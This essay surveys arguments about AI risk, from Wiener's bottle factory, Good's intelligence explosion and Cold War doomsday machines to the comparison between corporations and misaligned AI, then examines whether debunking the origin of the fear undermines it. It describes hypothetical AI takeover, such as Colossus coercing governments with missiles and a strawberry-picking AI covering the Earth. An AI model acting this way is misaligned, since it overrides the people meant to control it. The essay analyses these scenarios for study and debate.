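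Although the two arguments are logically separate, the 1954 edition of Wiener's book already contains a short version of the later one. He compares a machine that cannot learn to the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for money and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. He compares a machine that can learn to a genie, which is in no way obliged to decide as we would. He then extends the warning to organisations, saying that a monkey's paw "of skin and bone" is just as deadly as one made of iron. This is an early and rather good statement of the resemblance claim. It does not support the origin claim much, because Wiener starts with tales about magic, applies them to machines, and only then reaches corporations.

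The timing of Wiener's change of mind also suggests that the technology prompted it. Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the company's checkers program, later commented on one of Wiener's calmer papers. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that in 1952 Wiener still thought the dangers of machines were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". By 1960 Wiener was warning that the catastrophe Samuel Butler had foreseen was coming "nearer and nearer". The Cold War had been going on throughout, but hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles had made it more dangerous. The arms race may therefore also have influenced him, though the reason he gave was that machines had learned to play checkers.

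Samuel disagreed in a reply published in *Science* later in 1960 and excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel*. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote. He argued that a machine has no will, and that its apparent intentions are its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects a machine to become hostile, but it doesn't address the example of the bottle factory, which goes wrong by doing exactly what its owner specified. Samuel also concedes a good deal by allowing for "subsidiary intentions", since Wiener was worried about what a machine might derive from its instructions.

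### Turing and Good

Two British codebreakers of the Second World War wrote about machines with even less reference to institutions. Turing (1951) gave *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the talk in which he referred his audience to Butler, on a BBC radio discussion programme. He thought that once machines began to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", a passage that Muehlhauser (2012) quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. His reasons were that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He mentioned intellectuals who were afraid of losing their jobs, but thought they were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying.

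I. J. Good, who had been the chief statistician in Turing's codebreaking team, described how machines could come to surpass humans in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave humans far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good wanted one built soon, and he opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on it.

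Turing, Good and Wiener all did war work for their governments, but their published arguments about machines do not depend on anything they learned from working for a government. The experience may still have shaped their thinking where they did not mention it. Showing this would take letters, diaries or a comparison with people who had different wartime experiences.

### Megamachines

Other writers focused on institutions. Lewis Mumford, the American historian of technology and cities, argued in *The Myth of the Machine* (1967) that the first complex machine consisted of people. The pharaohs built the pyramids with simple tools and an enormous workforce. Scribes and overseers passed orders down, and each labourer did one narrow task. Mumford called this a megamachine, and regarded the ancient army as another version of it. In *The Pentagon of Power* (1970), he argued that modern states had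 rebuilt the megamachine, replacing many of its human parts with computers and nuclear weapons. He disliked the obedience that the original megamachine depended on, so a perfectly obedient computer would not have reassured him.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, raised both kinds of worry in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He described how Pentagon computers had turned reports of secret bombing in Cambodia into false records of raids elsewhere, which was misuse, because officials wanted the records falsified. He also described huge programs that organisations still depended on but no longer understood. Teams of programmers had patched them for years, and nobody had intended them to become incomprehensible. Weizenbaum blamed institutions for relying on such programs, but a well-meaning institution would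 find them just as hard to understand.

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner examined the long-standing idea that technology has escaped human control. His main explanation was "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have; he did not think machines had acquired wills. A large technical organisation may look for a mission that fits its equipment, gain influence over the politicians who are supposed to direct it, or discover a crisis that only it can solve, and its staff can do all this in good faith. Such an organisation resembles Wiener's bottle factory more than Dubarle's all-seeing state, though Winner was describing people throughout. He ended with *Frankenstein*, and thought Victor's real failing was abandoning the powerful thing he had made.

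### Machines with missiles

During the Cold War, the fear of armies and the fear of machines could be the same fear. Wiener thought in 1960 that non-learning automata were probably already in use for push-button war. That year, the strategist Herman Kahn described a hypothetical "Doomsday Machine" in *On Thermonuclear War*, a computer that would destroy all life on earth if its sensors registered a set number of nuclear explosions on American soil. Kahn thought it would deter an enemy very well, but he rejected it, chiefly because nobody could control it.

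Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) gives such a device to the Soviet Union. A deranged American general orders an attack, nobody can reach one damaged bomber by radio, and the device goes off. Its builders had made it impossible to stop because an enemy has less to fear from a threat that somebody can call off. They had also kept it secret, so it could not deter anyone. The film shows misuse, official stupidity and a machine that nobody can interrupt, but not misalignment, because the device does what its builders intended.

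D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, tells almost the opposite story. The American government gives a computer, Colossus, control of its missiles so that no angry or frightened person can start a war. Colossus finds a Soviet counterpart and links to it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles to force them to restore it. Colossus then takes over the world and prevents war, as its makers had asked. The governments, which had built their computers as rivals, begin to work together once they see the danger, but by then it is too late to help them.

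Real governments were more cautious about handing the decision to a machine. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, could pass on launch orders after the high command had died, but its designers left the last step to a few officers in a bunker. Human judgement had already mattered in September 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly decided that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

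Scholars also extended Burke's idea of the sublime to these weapons. David Nye's *American Technological Sublime* (1994) describes the awe and national pride Americans felt at railways, bridges and dams. The atomic bomb spoiled this feeling, because Burke's sublime required a safe place to watch from and the bomb left none. Frances Ferguson's essay *The Nuclear Sublime* (1984) came closer to the critics' charge of displacement. She argued that in the nuclear sublime, as in older kinds, people imagine a power that threatens their freedom and consistently locate that power in the wrong place. She may well be right about the bomb. A warhead has no goals, and anyone who dreads it without thinking of the governments that aim it overlooks whoever makes the decision. Her point also fits *Dr. Strangelove*, where the blame belongs to generals and ministers. It is less useful for *Colossus*, because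 by the end the governments no longer control the missiles.

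## The argument that corporations and markets are already misaligned machines

Norbert Wiener compared organisations with dangerous machines in order to warn about both. Since about 2010, several writers have made much the same comparison, and some have concluded that the machines are nothing to worry about. These writers disagree about whether the resemblance makes fear of AI more or less reasonable.

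### A Singularity in the past

In the 1990s the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge urged people to prepare for a "Singularity", when machines would quickly pass human intelligence and transform the human condition. In a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi replied that it had already happened. He identified it with the Industrial Revolution and said it was over by the end of 1918. He found everything people expect of a Singularity in the long nineteenth century. Technology grew exponentially, and even geniuses could not predict where it would lead. Vast, inhuman systems for processing information appeared, namely markets and modern bureaucracies, which treat men and women "like straw dogs", the ritual figures that people in ancient China threw away after a sacrifice.

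Shalizi said these systems have an implacable drive to expand. He avoided the words "agenda" and "purpose" because they sounded too human, and he did not think the systems were intelligent in the way people are. In his view, then, something can spread across the world and crush people without intending anything. He called the idea "semi-crank", and the post is more a provocation than an argument. But even taken literally, it gives no reason to rule out a second Singularity. If people have already built one set of huge systems they could not control, it should be easier to believe they might build another.

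In *The Handover*, the political theorist David Runciman (2023) makes a similar argument about states and corporations. He starts from Hobbes's artificial man and treats modern states and corporations as artificial agents that people built to make their lives safer and easier. He calls the change these agents caused the First Singularity. He argues that people can copy them, unlike ancient Rome, and that much the same blueprint has therefore worked in both Denmark and South Korea. He credits them with longer lives and less poverty, and blames them for world wars and colonial exploitation. He writes that if nuclear war or the exhaustion of natural resources ends the world, states and corporations will have caused it.

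Runciman still takes the danger from AI seriously. He expects states and corporations to fight over who controls it, and he raises the possibility that all three kinds of artificial agent will co-operate and leave people out. States and corporations have always been shaped to some degree by the people in them, and he warns that thinking machines may change that.

### Chiang's strawberry picker

Ted Chiang's 2021 remark about fears of capitalism was a short version of an argument he had made in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, a December 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News. The essay begins with an AI imagined by Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. The AI's task is to pick strawberries. It keeps redesigning itself to pick more, and works out that the best way is to destroy civilisation and cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Nobody in the story means any harm, so it is a clear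 case of misalignment. Chiang wrote that most people find the scenario absurd, and he wanted to explain why so many technologists do not.

1. The idea of superintelligence is so poorly defined that people could imagine it taking almost any form with equal justification. It might be a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems.
2. Technologists nevertheless imagine a machine that pursues one goal without limit, destroys its competitors and lets nobody stop it.
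3. Technology companies already behave like this, and the people who run them have adopted the same attitude.
4. So technologists have unconsciously made "a devil in their own image".
5. So their fear, though probably genuine, does not reflect a real threat.

Step 4 is a claim of projection, though Chiang does not use Freud's word. He supports it by naming people who he says have the ruthless attitude themselves, including Musk and Bill Gates, and by describing how companies behave. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, for example, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings. Chiang also considers whether big technology companies were spreading the fear as a distraction. He rejects this because Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, would have had good reason to spread it but was complacent about AI.

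The argument depends mostly on step 1. If there is a good reason to expect a capable machine with a badly chosen goal to go to extremes, technologists may have imagined such a machine because they understood that reason, and projection isn't needed to explain it. Wiener gave a reason of this kind in 1960 with his bottle factory. Even if step 1 is true, it is not very reassuring. One reader who commented on the essay at Slate Star Codex argued that if superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, assuming that most of them are safe to live with shows a lack of imagination. Another wrote that if Chiang's harmless mathematician cared only about proving theorems and had the power, he would rebuild other people's atoms into part of his brain so that he could prove better ones.

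The essay's more original argument is about insight, which Chiang defines as the ability to recognise patterns in one's own behaviour. He used to find it odd that the machines in these stories could solve problems no human could, yet never asked whether what they were doing was a good idea. Then he realised that corporations already behave this way. The people who run them are presumably capable of insight, he argues, but capitalism does not reward them for using it, and leads them to replace their own judgement of what is good with whatever the market decides.

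Chiang's description of companies is perceptive, but it undermines the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would abandon a harmful goal. In his account, companies full of people with insight carry on regardless because their incentives reward something else. A strawberry-picking machine could likewise understand exactly what it was doing, ask whether it was a good idea, and conclude that it was, because the only standard it applied was the number of strawberries. Chiang writes that such a machine "ought to realize" that covering the planet in strawberry fields is in nobody's interest, but it might well realise this and still have no reason to stop.

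### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander made a similar point about Facebook in January 2018. The people who make up the company know that people value friendships offline, he wrote, but nothing rewards the company for acting on that knowledge. He placed corporations in a wider class of processes that push relentlessly towards one thing, such as evolution, which favours whatever reproduces, and politics, which favours whatever wins elections. He expected superintelligent machines to belong to the same class and therefore to resemble corporations in some ways.

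He found it strange to treat this likeness as evidence against the danger. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, because the same process drives both, but nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible. If a corporation can pursue profit at the expense of things its own employees care about, then such behaviour is at least possible, and there is one less reason to doubt that machines could do the same.

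Alexander's second objection was that people who hunt for resemblances always find them. He illustrated this with a parody that explains black holes as a projection by physicists. In the parody, star scientists such as Einstein help science departments suck resources away from the humanities, so Einstein imagined stars that suck in everything around them. Alexander, a psychiatrist, also said he is very reluctant to diagnose projection in a patient he does not know well. He described amateurs who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children, decide that she hates them herself, and are shocked to learn that the husband is abusing the children.

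He also thought Chiang had the history wrong. Alexander traced the modern theory to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who he thought was living in Chicago at the time, and said that Silicon Valley took an interest only later. Turing, Good and Wiener had raised similar concerns even earlier, and none of them ran a technology company. A defender of Chiang could still make the narrower claim that projection explains why the idea caught on among technology executives. That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether the theory is correct.

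These are good objections to Chiang's reasoning, but they do almost nothing to show that AI is dangerous. The first person to comment on the post said so. Alexander replied that he would answer an argument about the danger itself if Chiang made one, and linked to a long FAQ he had written on superintelligence. The commenter answered, fairly, that Chiang's step 1 was an argument about the danger. Alexander's warning about resemblances also applies to his own side. People who worry about AI often cite corporations as proof of what a goal-driven system will do, and they too can pick the resemblances that suit them.

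### Corporations as slow AI

Charles Stross, another science fiction writer, used the comparison to make predictions. In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Germany in December 2017, he called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. He read out an eighteenth-century definition of a corporation as a body with perpetual succession and an artificial form that can act in several respects as an individual, and asked the audience whether it sounded like software. He called Tesla a battery maximiser, after the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that tries to turn everything it can reach into paperclips and cannot change its goal.

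Stross distinguished a corporation's overt goal, such as making beer or selling insurance, from the implicit goal all corporations share, bringing in revenue. A company that fails to do this goes bankrupt, or a larger company takes it over. Usually it earns revenue by pursuing the overt goal, but sometimes it changes its surroundings so that it earns money anyway. Carmakers, for example, paid lobbyists to get the roads, fuel and favourable laws they needed. Together with the oil, road-building and insurance industries, they formed a system that kills about 1.25 million people a year by Stross's figures, though almost no one in it wants to kill people.

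Stross used the history of companies to predict how they would use new technologies. His model implies that an AI industry would try to rewrite the rules around it, much as carmakers did. He dismissed the Singularity as a warmed-over Christian heresy and saw little sign of human-like, self-directed AI coming soon. His forecast about self-directed AI has aged badly, but the comparison with carmakers does not depend on it, because it is about how companies behave and would hold whether or not their products were dangerous in themselves.

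### Shoggoths and the charge of a category error

The shoggoth, a rebellious servant in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, became a popular image of AI soon after chatbots appeared. A widely shared drawing shows a large language model, an AI system that produces text, as a heap of tentacles and eyes behind a human mask. In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, an essay in The Economist, Farrell and Shalizi (2023) accepted the picture and argued that markets and bureaucracies are much older cousins of language models.

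Henry Farrell, a political scientist, developed the argument in *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023). In small traditional communities, people knew those who had power over them. Modern societies rely on markets, bureaucracies and mass democracy, which handle far more information than any one person can. A company that makes car batteries can buy lithium knowing its price but not how anyone mines it. These systems are very useful, but they look monstrous to someone who has lost a job to a distant change in demand or been misclassified by a bureaucracy. A language model condenses vast amounts of human writing in a similar way. Farrell adds that Lovecraft's original monsters expressed his racist fear of immigrants and his hatred of modern life, which fits the older pattern of masters who dread their servants.

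Farrell wrote that anyone who understands this properly stops worrying about the Singularity, and that machine-learning systems will not rise up and overturn us "any more (or any less)" than markets, bureaucracy and democracy already have. With "or any less", Farrell concedes a good deal. In Farrell's own account, markets, bureaucracy and democracy sweep away older forms of life and leave people at their mercy, so another such system would be worth worrying about even if it never felt any anger.

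The argument became more formal in 2025, when Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues published *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* in *Science*. The paper argued that people should not see large models primarily as intelligent agents, and compared the models to writing and other earlier inventions that let people use what others have learned. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) went further and called it a category error to regard such models as self-motivated agents in the making.

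The argument's central idea is coarse-graining, which means replacing a complicated reality with a summary that drops most of the detail. Prices, census categories and opinion polls are all coarse-grainings, and so is a language model, which captures statistical patterns in a huge body of text. Such summaries can do great harm. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into broad grades to make it easy to buy and sell. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to move the whole lot into a higher-priced grade. Farmers felt robbed but struggled to explain how. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. A critic who thinks such cases deserve more attention than hypothetical misaligned AI has a strong point.

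Farrell and Shalizi give two further reasons for the charge of a category error. The first is that neither markets nor AI systems have anything one could reasonably call intentions, although people have long talked about both as if they did. The second is that language models are "not, in fact, optimizers". An optimising algorithm adjusts a model's parameters during training, but that does not mean the trained model maximises anything. They cite a 2026 paper by Alexander Hägele and colleagues for the finding that models tend to become incoherent "hot messes" the longer they reason, which is a different problem from a paperclip maximiser pursuing a single goal.

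The agents of 2026 make the comparison with libraries and languages much harder to defend. An agent is a language model run in a loop by a program that gives it a task and tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes an instruction, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next step, until it signals that the task is finished. Unlike a library, such an agent can work on a software project for hours without help. Its training also differs from summarising text, because reinforcement learning can strengthen methods that no human author has described.

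Farrell and Shalizi could answer that the assignment still comes from a person, so the agent is not self-motivated. That is often true, but Wiener's bottle factory also got its goal from a person, and the trouble came from how it pursued that goal. Their point about coherence still stands. If agents fail mostly because they act incoherently, the danger looks more like a series of industrial accidents than a rival with a plan. Researchers need to test whether agents fail this way, because a rule about categories cannot settle it in advance.

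The position also contains a tension. Shalizi said in 2010 that markets and bureaucracies have no purposes yet expand relentlessly, and the 2026 paper describes them as "regularly indifferent, and sometimes inimical" to the people who live under them. If things without intentions can behave this way, showing that AI systems lack intentions does not show that they are safe. Farrell and Shalizi say they are not trying to test theories of superintelligence or predict the future. They want social scientists and computer scientists to study what AI does to institutions now, and people can accept that programme without accepting the claim about categories.

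### Whether a corporation has goals of its own

The resemblance claim assumes that a corporation can want something that its members do not. The philosopher Christian List defends this in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals according to its beliefs. Economists explain what firms do by attributing goals and beliefs to them, and scholars of international relations do the same for states. List argues that if good explanations require this assumption, we have provisional grounds to think that firms and states really are agents. He suggests treating them as AI systems whose hardware is social rather than electronic. Not everyone agrees that groups are agents. Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals: Do Groups Really Exist?* (2026) contrasts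 this view with an evolutionary account of how individuals align their intentions.

List and his colleague Philip Pettit have drawn on formal results about how groups combine their members' judgements. For example, three directors might agree to sell a medicine only if it works, is safe and is legal to sell, and decide each point by majority vote. Anna doubts that it works, Ben doubts that it is safe and Carla doubts that it is legal, but each of them accepts the other two points. Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the company sells the medicine, although all three directors believe it should not. No director is wicked or careless, and the decision comes from how the company combines their opinions.

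This is the best support for the idea that institutions can act against the wishes of everyone in them, and it does not depend on metaphor. It also has practical consequences for assigning responsibility. Nearly two hundred people died when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List calls this shortfall a responsibility gap and expects AI systems to create such gaps too.

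He also identifies an important difference between groups and AI systems. What a group believes and does depends entirely on what its members believe and do, so the group cannot change unless a member does. People merely cause an AI system to exist, somewhat as parents cause a child to exist, and once it is running it may need little or no help from them. Shalizi noticed the same difference in *On Shoggothim* (2023), a post on his blog Three-Toed Sloth, where he wrote that markets, corporations and states "actually run on human beings", whereas language models only take in what humans have produced.

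### Why corporations have not destroyed the world

The comparison between corporations and AI can support a better objection than Chiang's. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has objected that one argument for AI risk "also appears to apply to human groups such as corporations". Corporations are more capable than individuals and have goals that conflict with other people's, yet they have not wiped out humanity. An argument that implies they should have is flawed. The resemblance is therefore evidence against the danger from AI, provided that corporations and advanced AI systems are alike in the ways that matter for human survival.

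In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky examined the argument that corporations and markets are already misaligned machines. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, discussed some of the same points in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?* The table draws on both and on work by List and others.

| | A corporation | An advanced AI system |
|---|---|---|
| What it runs on | People, who can refuse an order, resign or leak documents | Computer chips; a model may refuse a request, but its copies will probably make the same choice |
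| Speed | It can do a great deal of work at once, but reacts no faster than people do | It can do a great deal of work at once and also react much faster than people |
| Copying | It has to recruit and train new people, who may disagree with each other | Its operators can run identical copies wherever they have enough chips |
| Range of skill | Far beyond any individual when people can divide up the work, and otherwise about as good as its best members | Possibly beyond any human even when nobody can divide up the work |
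| Legal control | Courts can fine the company and punish its managers | It has no money or freedom to lose, so the law has to reach its developers and users |
| Improving itself | It can reorganise its staff but cannot redesign their brains | It could help to redesign its own algorithms |

A corporation's most important safeguard is the people in it. Yudkowsky observes that even a tobacco company consists entirely of people who would object to becoming paperclips. These people also have private interests that keep the company from pursuing profit without limit. An executive may decide against having a rival's chief executive murdered, for example, because he would be the one to go to prison, while most of the gain would go to other people. This safeguard is far from perfect, since armies and colonial companies found plenty of people willing to kill strangers. But employees refuse much more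 readily when they or their families would be among the victims, as they would be in human extinction.

Speed matters because it determines whether anyone can intervene. Miles distinguishes throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, from latency, the time it takes to deal with any one thing. Posting a box of computer disks has high throughput because it delivers a lot of data at once, but it also has high latency because the data takes days to arrive. Similarly, a corporation can do more by hiring more people, but it cannot respond faster than the people inside it. Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of why governments can control corporations. Wiener's worry about a machine that finishes before anyone understands what it is doing therefore hardly applies to a company.

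Corporations are also less intelligent than they seem, because some work is hard to divide among people. Boeing can design a better airliner than any single engineer could because its engineers can divide the work. Strategy is harder to divide, and in 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team open to anyone on the internet. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* similarly judges that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent Einstein's general relativity.

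Miles built a simple model of a company that always picks the best idea its staff offer. The quality of each person's idea is drawn at random from a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The best of a hundred ideas should then score about 150 on average, and the best of a thousand about 165. (Miles reports around 125 and 135, which would fit a narrower curve.) With either set of figures, ten times as many people add very little, and the company never has an idea that no human could have had. Real managers may also fail to recognise a good idea. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that an expert commentator took for a mistake but that more or less won the game. A committee of Go players would almost certainly have rejected the move.

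Some of the advantages in the right-hand column are ordinary features of software, such as speed and exact copying, and others are forecasts. Yudkowsky has in mind a superintelligence that has gone through Good's intelligence explosion and can outmanoeuvre everyone. Nobody has built such a system, and people who doubt that anyone will can reasonably give his comparison less weight. But the argument from corporate history works only if the differences are unimportant, and several of them are already real. People have survived corporations that were slow, depended on human staff, and faced governments and competitors of similar ability, which is weak evidence about how people would fare against a system without those limits.

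Corporations do not show that advanced AI will pursue a single goal to the point of destroying the world, partly because they are not that single-minded themselves. Yudkowsky notes that they often behave as if their executives were lazy, and that they can be strategically dumber than their own chief executives. Chiang's description of companies as monomaniacal is therefore somewhat exaggerated, whether or not it fits machines. Organisations do support the more modest conclusion that a system can act on a goal none of its parts would endorse, and can behave badly even when it contains all the knowledge it needs to behave well.

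Methods of control from company law apply only partly to AI. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, points out that a corporation's decisions can ultimately be traced to human agents and shareholders, while an AI system's actions may be opaque even to those who made it. If the law made a self-driving car a legal person, its manufacturer could tell victims to claim damages from the car, which owns nothing. List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if they were capable of moral reasoning or somebody had accepted liability for them. A published reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, calls the moral reasoning requirement too onerous, given the technical difficulties. Holding developers and operators liable for harm seems more practical, and courts already know how to do it.

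The differences in the table may also shrink, because corporations are changing. Stross observed in 2017 that a company keeps a human employee only as long as software cannot do the job more efficiently. Dean Ball, later the main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote in March 2025 that a chief executive's orders lose something at every step down the chain of command. He predicted that executives would soon be able to command thousands or millions of agents that readily obey. Farrell and Shalizi doubt that large organisations can work like this, since much of officials' work is adjusting conflicting goals to circumstances that nobody at the top foresaw. But a company that did replace its staff with obedient agents would lose the people who might have refused orders, and would be much more like the machine that Chiang's technologists fear than any company was in 2017.

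## Whether the origin of a fear counts against it

Ted Chiang thought that technologists imagine ruthless machines because they work in ruthless companies, and concluded that the machines pose no real threat. Scott Alexander mostly disputed this explanation of the fear. But even if Chiang was right about the technologists, and everyone else who worries about misaligned AI also got the worry from an employer, an army or a government, it is far from obvious what this would show about the machines.

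The genetic fallacy is the mistake of accepting or dismissing a claim purely because of where it came from. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) cites speculation that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from an agonising skin disease that reportedly causes self-loathing. Kahane thinks it would be absurd to doubt the views for this reason, because rejecting them requires finding flaws in the reasons Marx gave. Marxist theorists have themselves often dismissed other people's beliefs because of their origins.

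Even so, people can lose their justification for a belief by learning how they came to hold it. Someone who decided what to believe by flipping a coin would have no good reason to keep believing it. Kahane also mentions a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much. Both beliefs are unjustified because the process that caused them would have produced them whatever the facts were. Kahane calls such a process "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth. Having a cause does not by itself undermine a belief, since every belief has one.

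The cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, imagines believing that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen. The memory explains his belief and also supports it, since Owen is usually a boy's name. It is therefore no objection that he believes it only because of the name, though it would be a serious one if he believed it only because he had always hoped Tom would have a son.

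So the debunking claim needs more than a story about origins. In its best form it runs like this:

1. People's experience of institutions explains why they believe that misaligned AI is dangerous.
2. That experience would have led them to believe it whether or not it was true.
3. Nothing else supports the belief.
4. So the belief is unjustified.

Kahane calls the statement about what explains a belief the causal premise. To discredit the belief, this premise must establish that an off-track cause explains it and that nothing that tracks the truth does. If Einstein had been a more gifted musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity, but this does not discredit relativity. If Marx's illness merely drew his attention to something he had other reasons to believe, it does not discredit his belief. The same is true if the illness made him look for reasons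 and he found good ones, unless it also distorted his judgement of which reasons were good. Likewise, a programmer might first distrust machines because of a bad employer, then work through Norbert Wiener's example of the bottle factory and find nothing wrong with it. Her reason for distrusting machines would now be the example, even though the employer explains why she was interested.

Even when the argument succeeds, it shows only that a belief lacks support. Kahane stresses that it does not show the belief is false or justify believing the opposite. H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) illustrates this. In it, a man can carry enough atomic energy in a handbag to wreck half a city, and a world government takes over after a global war. In *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology*, Malik (2024) argues that Wells was worried about democracy as well as weapons, because he thought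 the common man a violent fool in public affairs and wanted an educated elite in charge. Malik may well be right about Wells, but American aircraft destroyed two cities with atomic bombs 31 years after the novel was published.

### What debunking does to a probability

Imagine 1,000 new technologies, of which 100 are dangerous. Someone who knows nothing else about one of them should put the chance that it is dangerous at 10%. Now suppose that experience of institutions leads people to fear 80% of new technologies, dangerous and harmless alike. They will fear 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and 720 of the 900 harmless ones. Of those 800 feared technologies, 80 are dangerous, which is again 10%.

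People's fear is therefore not evidence either way in this case. The critic's point matters to anyone who raised their estimate because so many people are afraid. They should lower it again, but to the 10% they started with, not to zero.

Next, suppose that researchers have a test that flags half of the dangerous technologies and a tenth of the harmless ones. Among the 800 that people fear, it flags 40 of the 80 dangerous ones and 72 of the 720 harmless ones. So 40 of the 112 flagged technologies, or about 36%, are dangerous. The fear's disreputable origin does not change this figure.

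Bayes' rule gives the same answers more quickly. The odds after seeing some evidence are the odds before it, multiplied by how many times as likely the evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't. The starting odds that the danger is real are 1 to 9. The fear is equally likely whether or not the danger is real (0.8 divided by 0.8 is 1), so the odds stay at 1 to 9. The warning is five times as likely if the danger is real, so the odds rise to 5 to 9, or 5 chances in 14.

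The result depends on two disputable assumptions. The first is that experience of institutions teaches people nothing about technology. If it led them to fear 80% of the dangerous technologies but only 40% of the harmless ones, they would fear 80 dangerous technologies and 360 harmless ones, so about 18% of the technologies they feared would be dangerous. A biased fear can still be evidence if real danger makes it more likely. The second assumption is that the test is independent of the fear. Frightened researchers might keep adjusting a test until it gave the warning they expected. Harmless technologies would then fail it nearly as often as dangerous ones, and the estimate would fall back towards 10%. A critic who suspects AI safety researchers of this can check how they designed their tests, which is much better than dismissing the results unread.

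### How three people came to worry

The causal premise is about actual people, so evidence from their lives can support or undermine it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro did much to shape the modern worry about misaligned AI, and all three were enthusiastic about advanced technology.

Yudkowsky grew up distrusting the institutions that restrain technology. His father used to say that the present system would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. Yudkowsky (2008) recalls in *Raised in Technophilia* that he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out* at the age of nine and took it as a hopeful answer to people who predicted famine or feared nuclear power. He came to assume that anyone who mentioned the risks of technology wanted either easy applause or a way to regulate it out of existence. If his feelings about institutions influenced his view of AI, they made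 him slower to see a danger.

In 1997 Yudkowsky argued for building a superintelligence as soon as possible. He reconstructs the argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, nothing anyone does matters, so that possibility can be ignored, and that if life has a meaning, humans have failed to discover it and need a superintelligence to discover it for them. Anyone who objected that the superintelligence would wipe out humanity must be saying either that this was the right thing to do or that there was no right thing to do. Yudkowsky later found more flaws in this argument than he could count, including the assumption that any mind that worked out what was right would necessarily do it. In 1998, as Konstantinou notes in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, he declared that his first allegiance was to the Singularity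 and not to humanity. Two years later he founded the Singularity Institute to help bring the Singularity about.

By then, an argument about nanotechnology (building machines molecule by molecule) had already made Yudkowsky notice that intelligent life on Earth could die out. He blamed himself for having been too attached to the benefits of technology to notice earlier. But the discovery hardly changed his plans, because he decided that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology, which gave him a new reason to do what he already wanted to do. His real change of mind came in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) says that he looked back at his 1997 designs, worked out what they would really have done, and realised that the risk he had been willing to run would have killed him. He also says that stopping to admit ignorance lowered a person's status, because others in the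 field respected people who were ready to write code.

This fits the causal premise badly, because a technical reason changed his mind, and the change went against both his hopes and his standing among his peers. However, this is his own account, written six years later as a conversion story, and he says he does not trust his reconstruction of what he used to think. The new belief also became his life's work. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, began from the impression that some dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief had guided him at each stage of his career, though its writer then doubted whether he could defend that framing. A taste for drama would be an off-track cause, and perhaps a more plausible one than capitalism, but it isn't a displaced fear of an institution.

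Bostrom also started out hopeful. Khatchadourian's New Yorker profile, *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), describes how Bostrom, as a graduate student in London in 1996, found the Extropians, a libertarian online group that wanted superintelligent machines to help end disease and death. According to Edge's *Nick Bostrom*, he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 to encourage public discussion of using technology to enhance human abilities. A friend from those years told Khatchadourian that Bostrom's interest in science grew out of a wish to live forever. That wish might bias someone towards believing superintelligence is possible, but it would be an odd reason to believe superintelligence will kill everyone.

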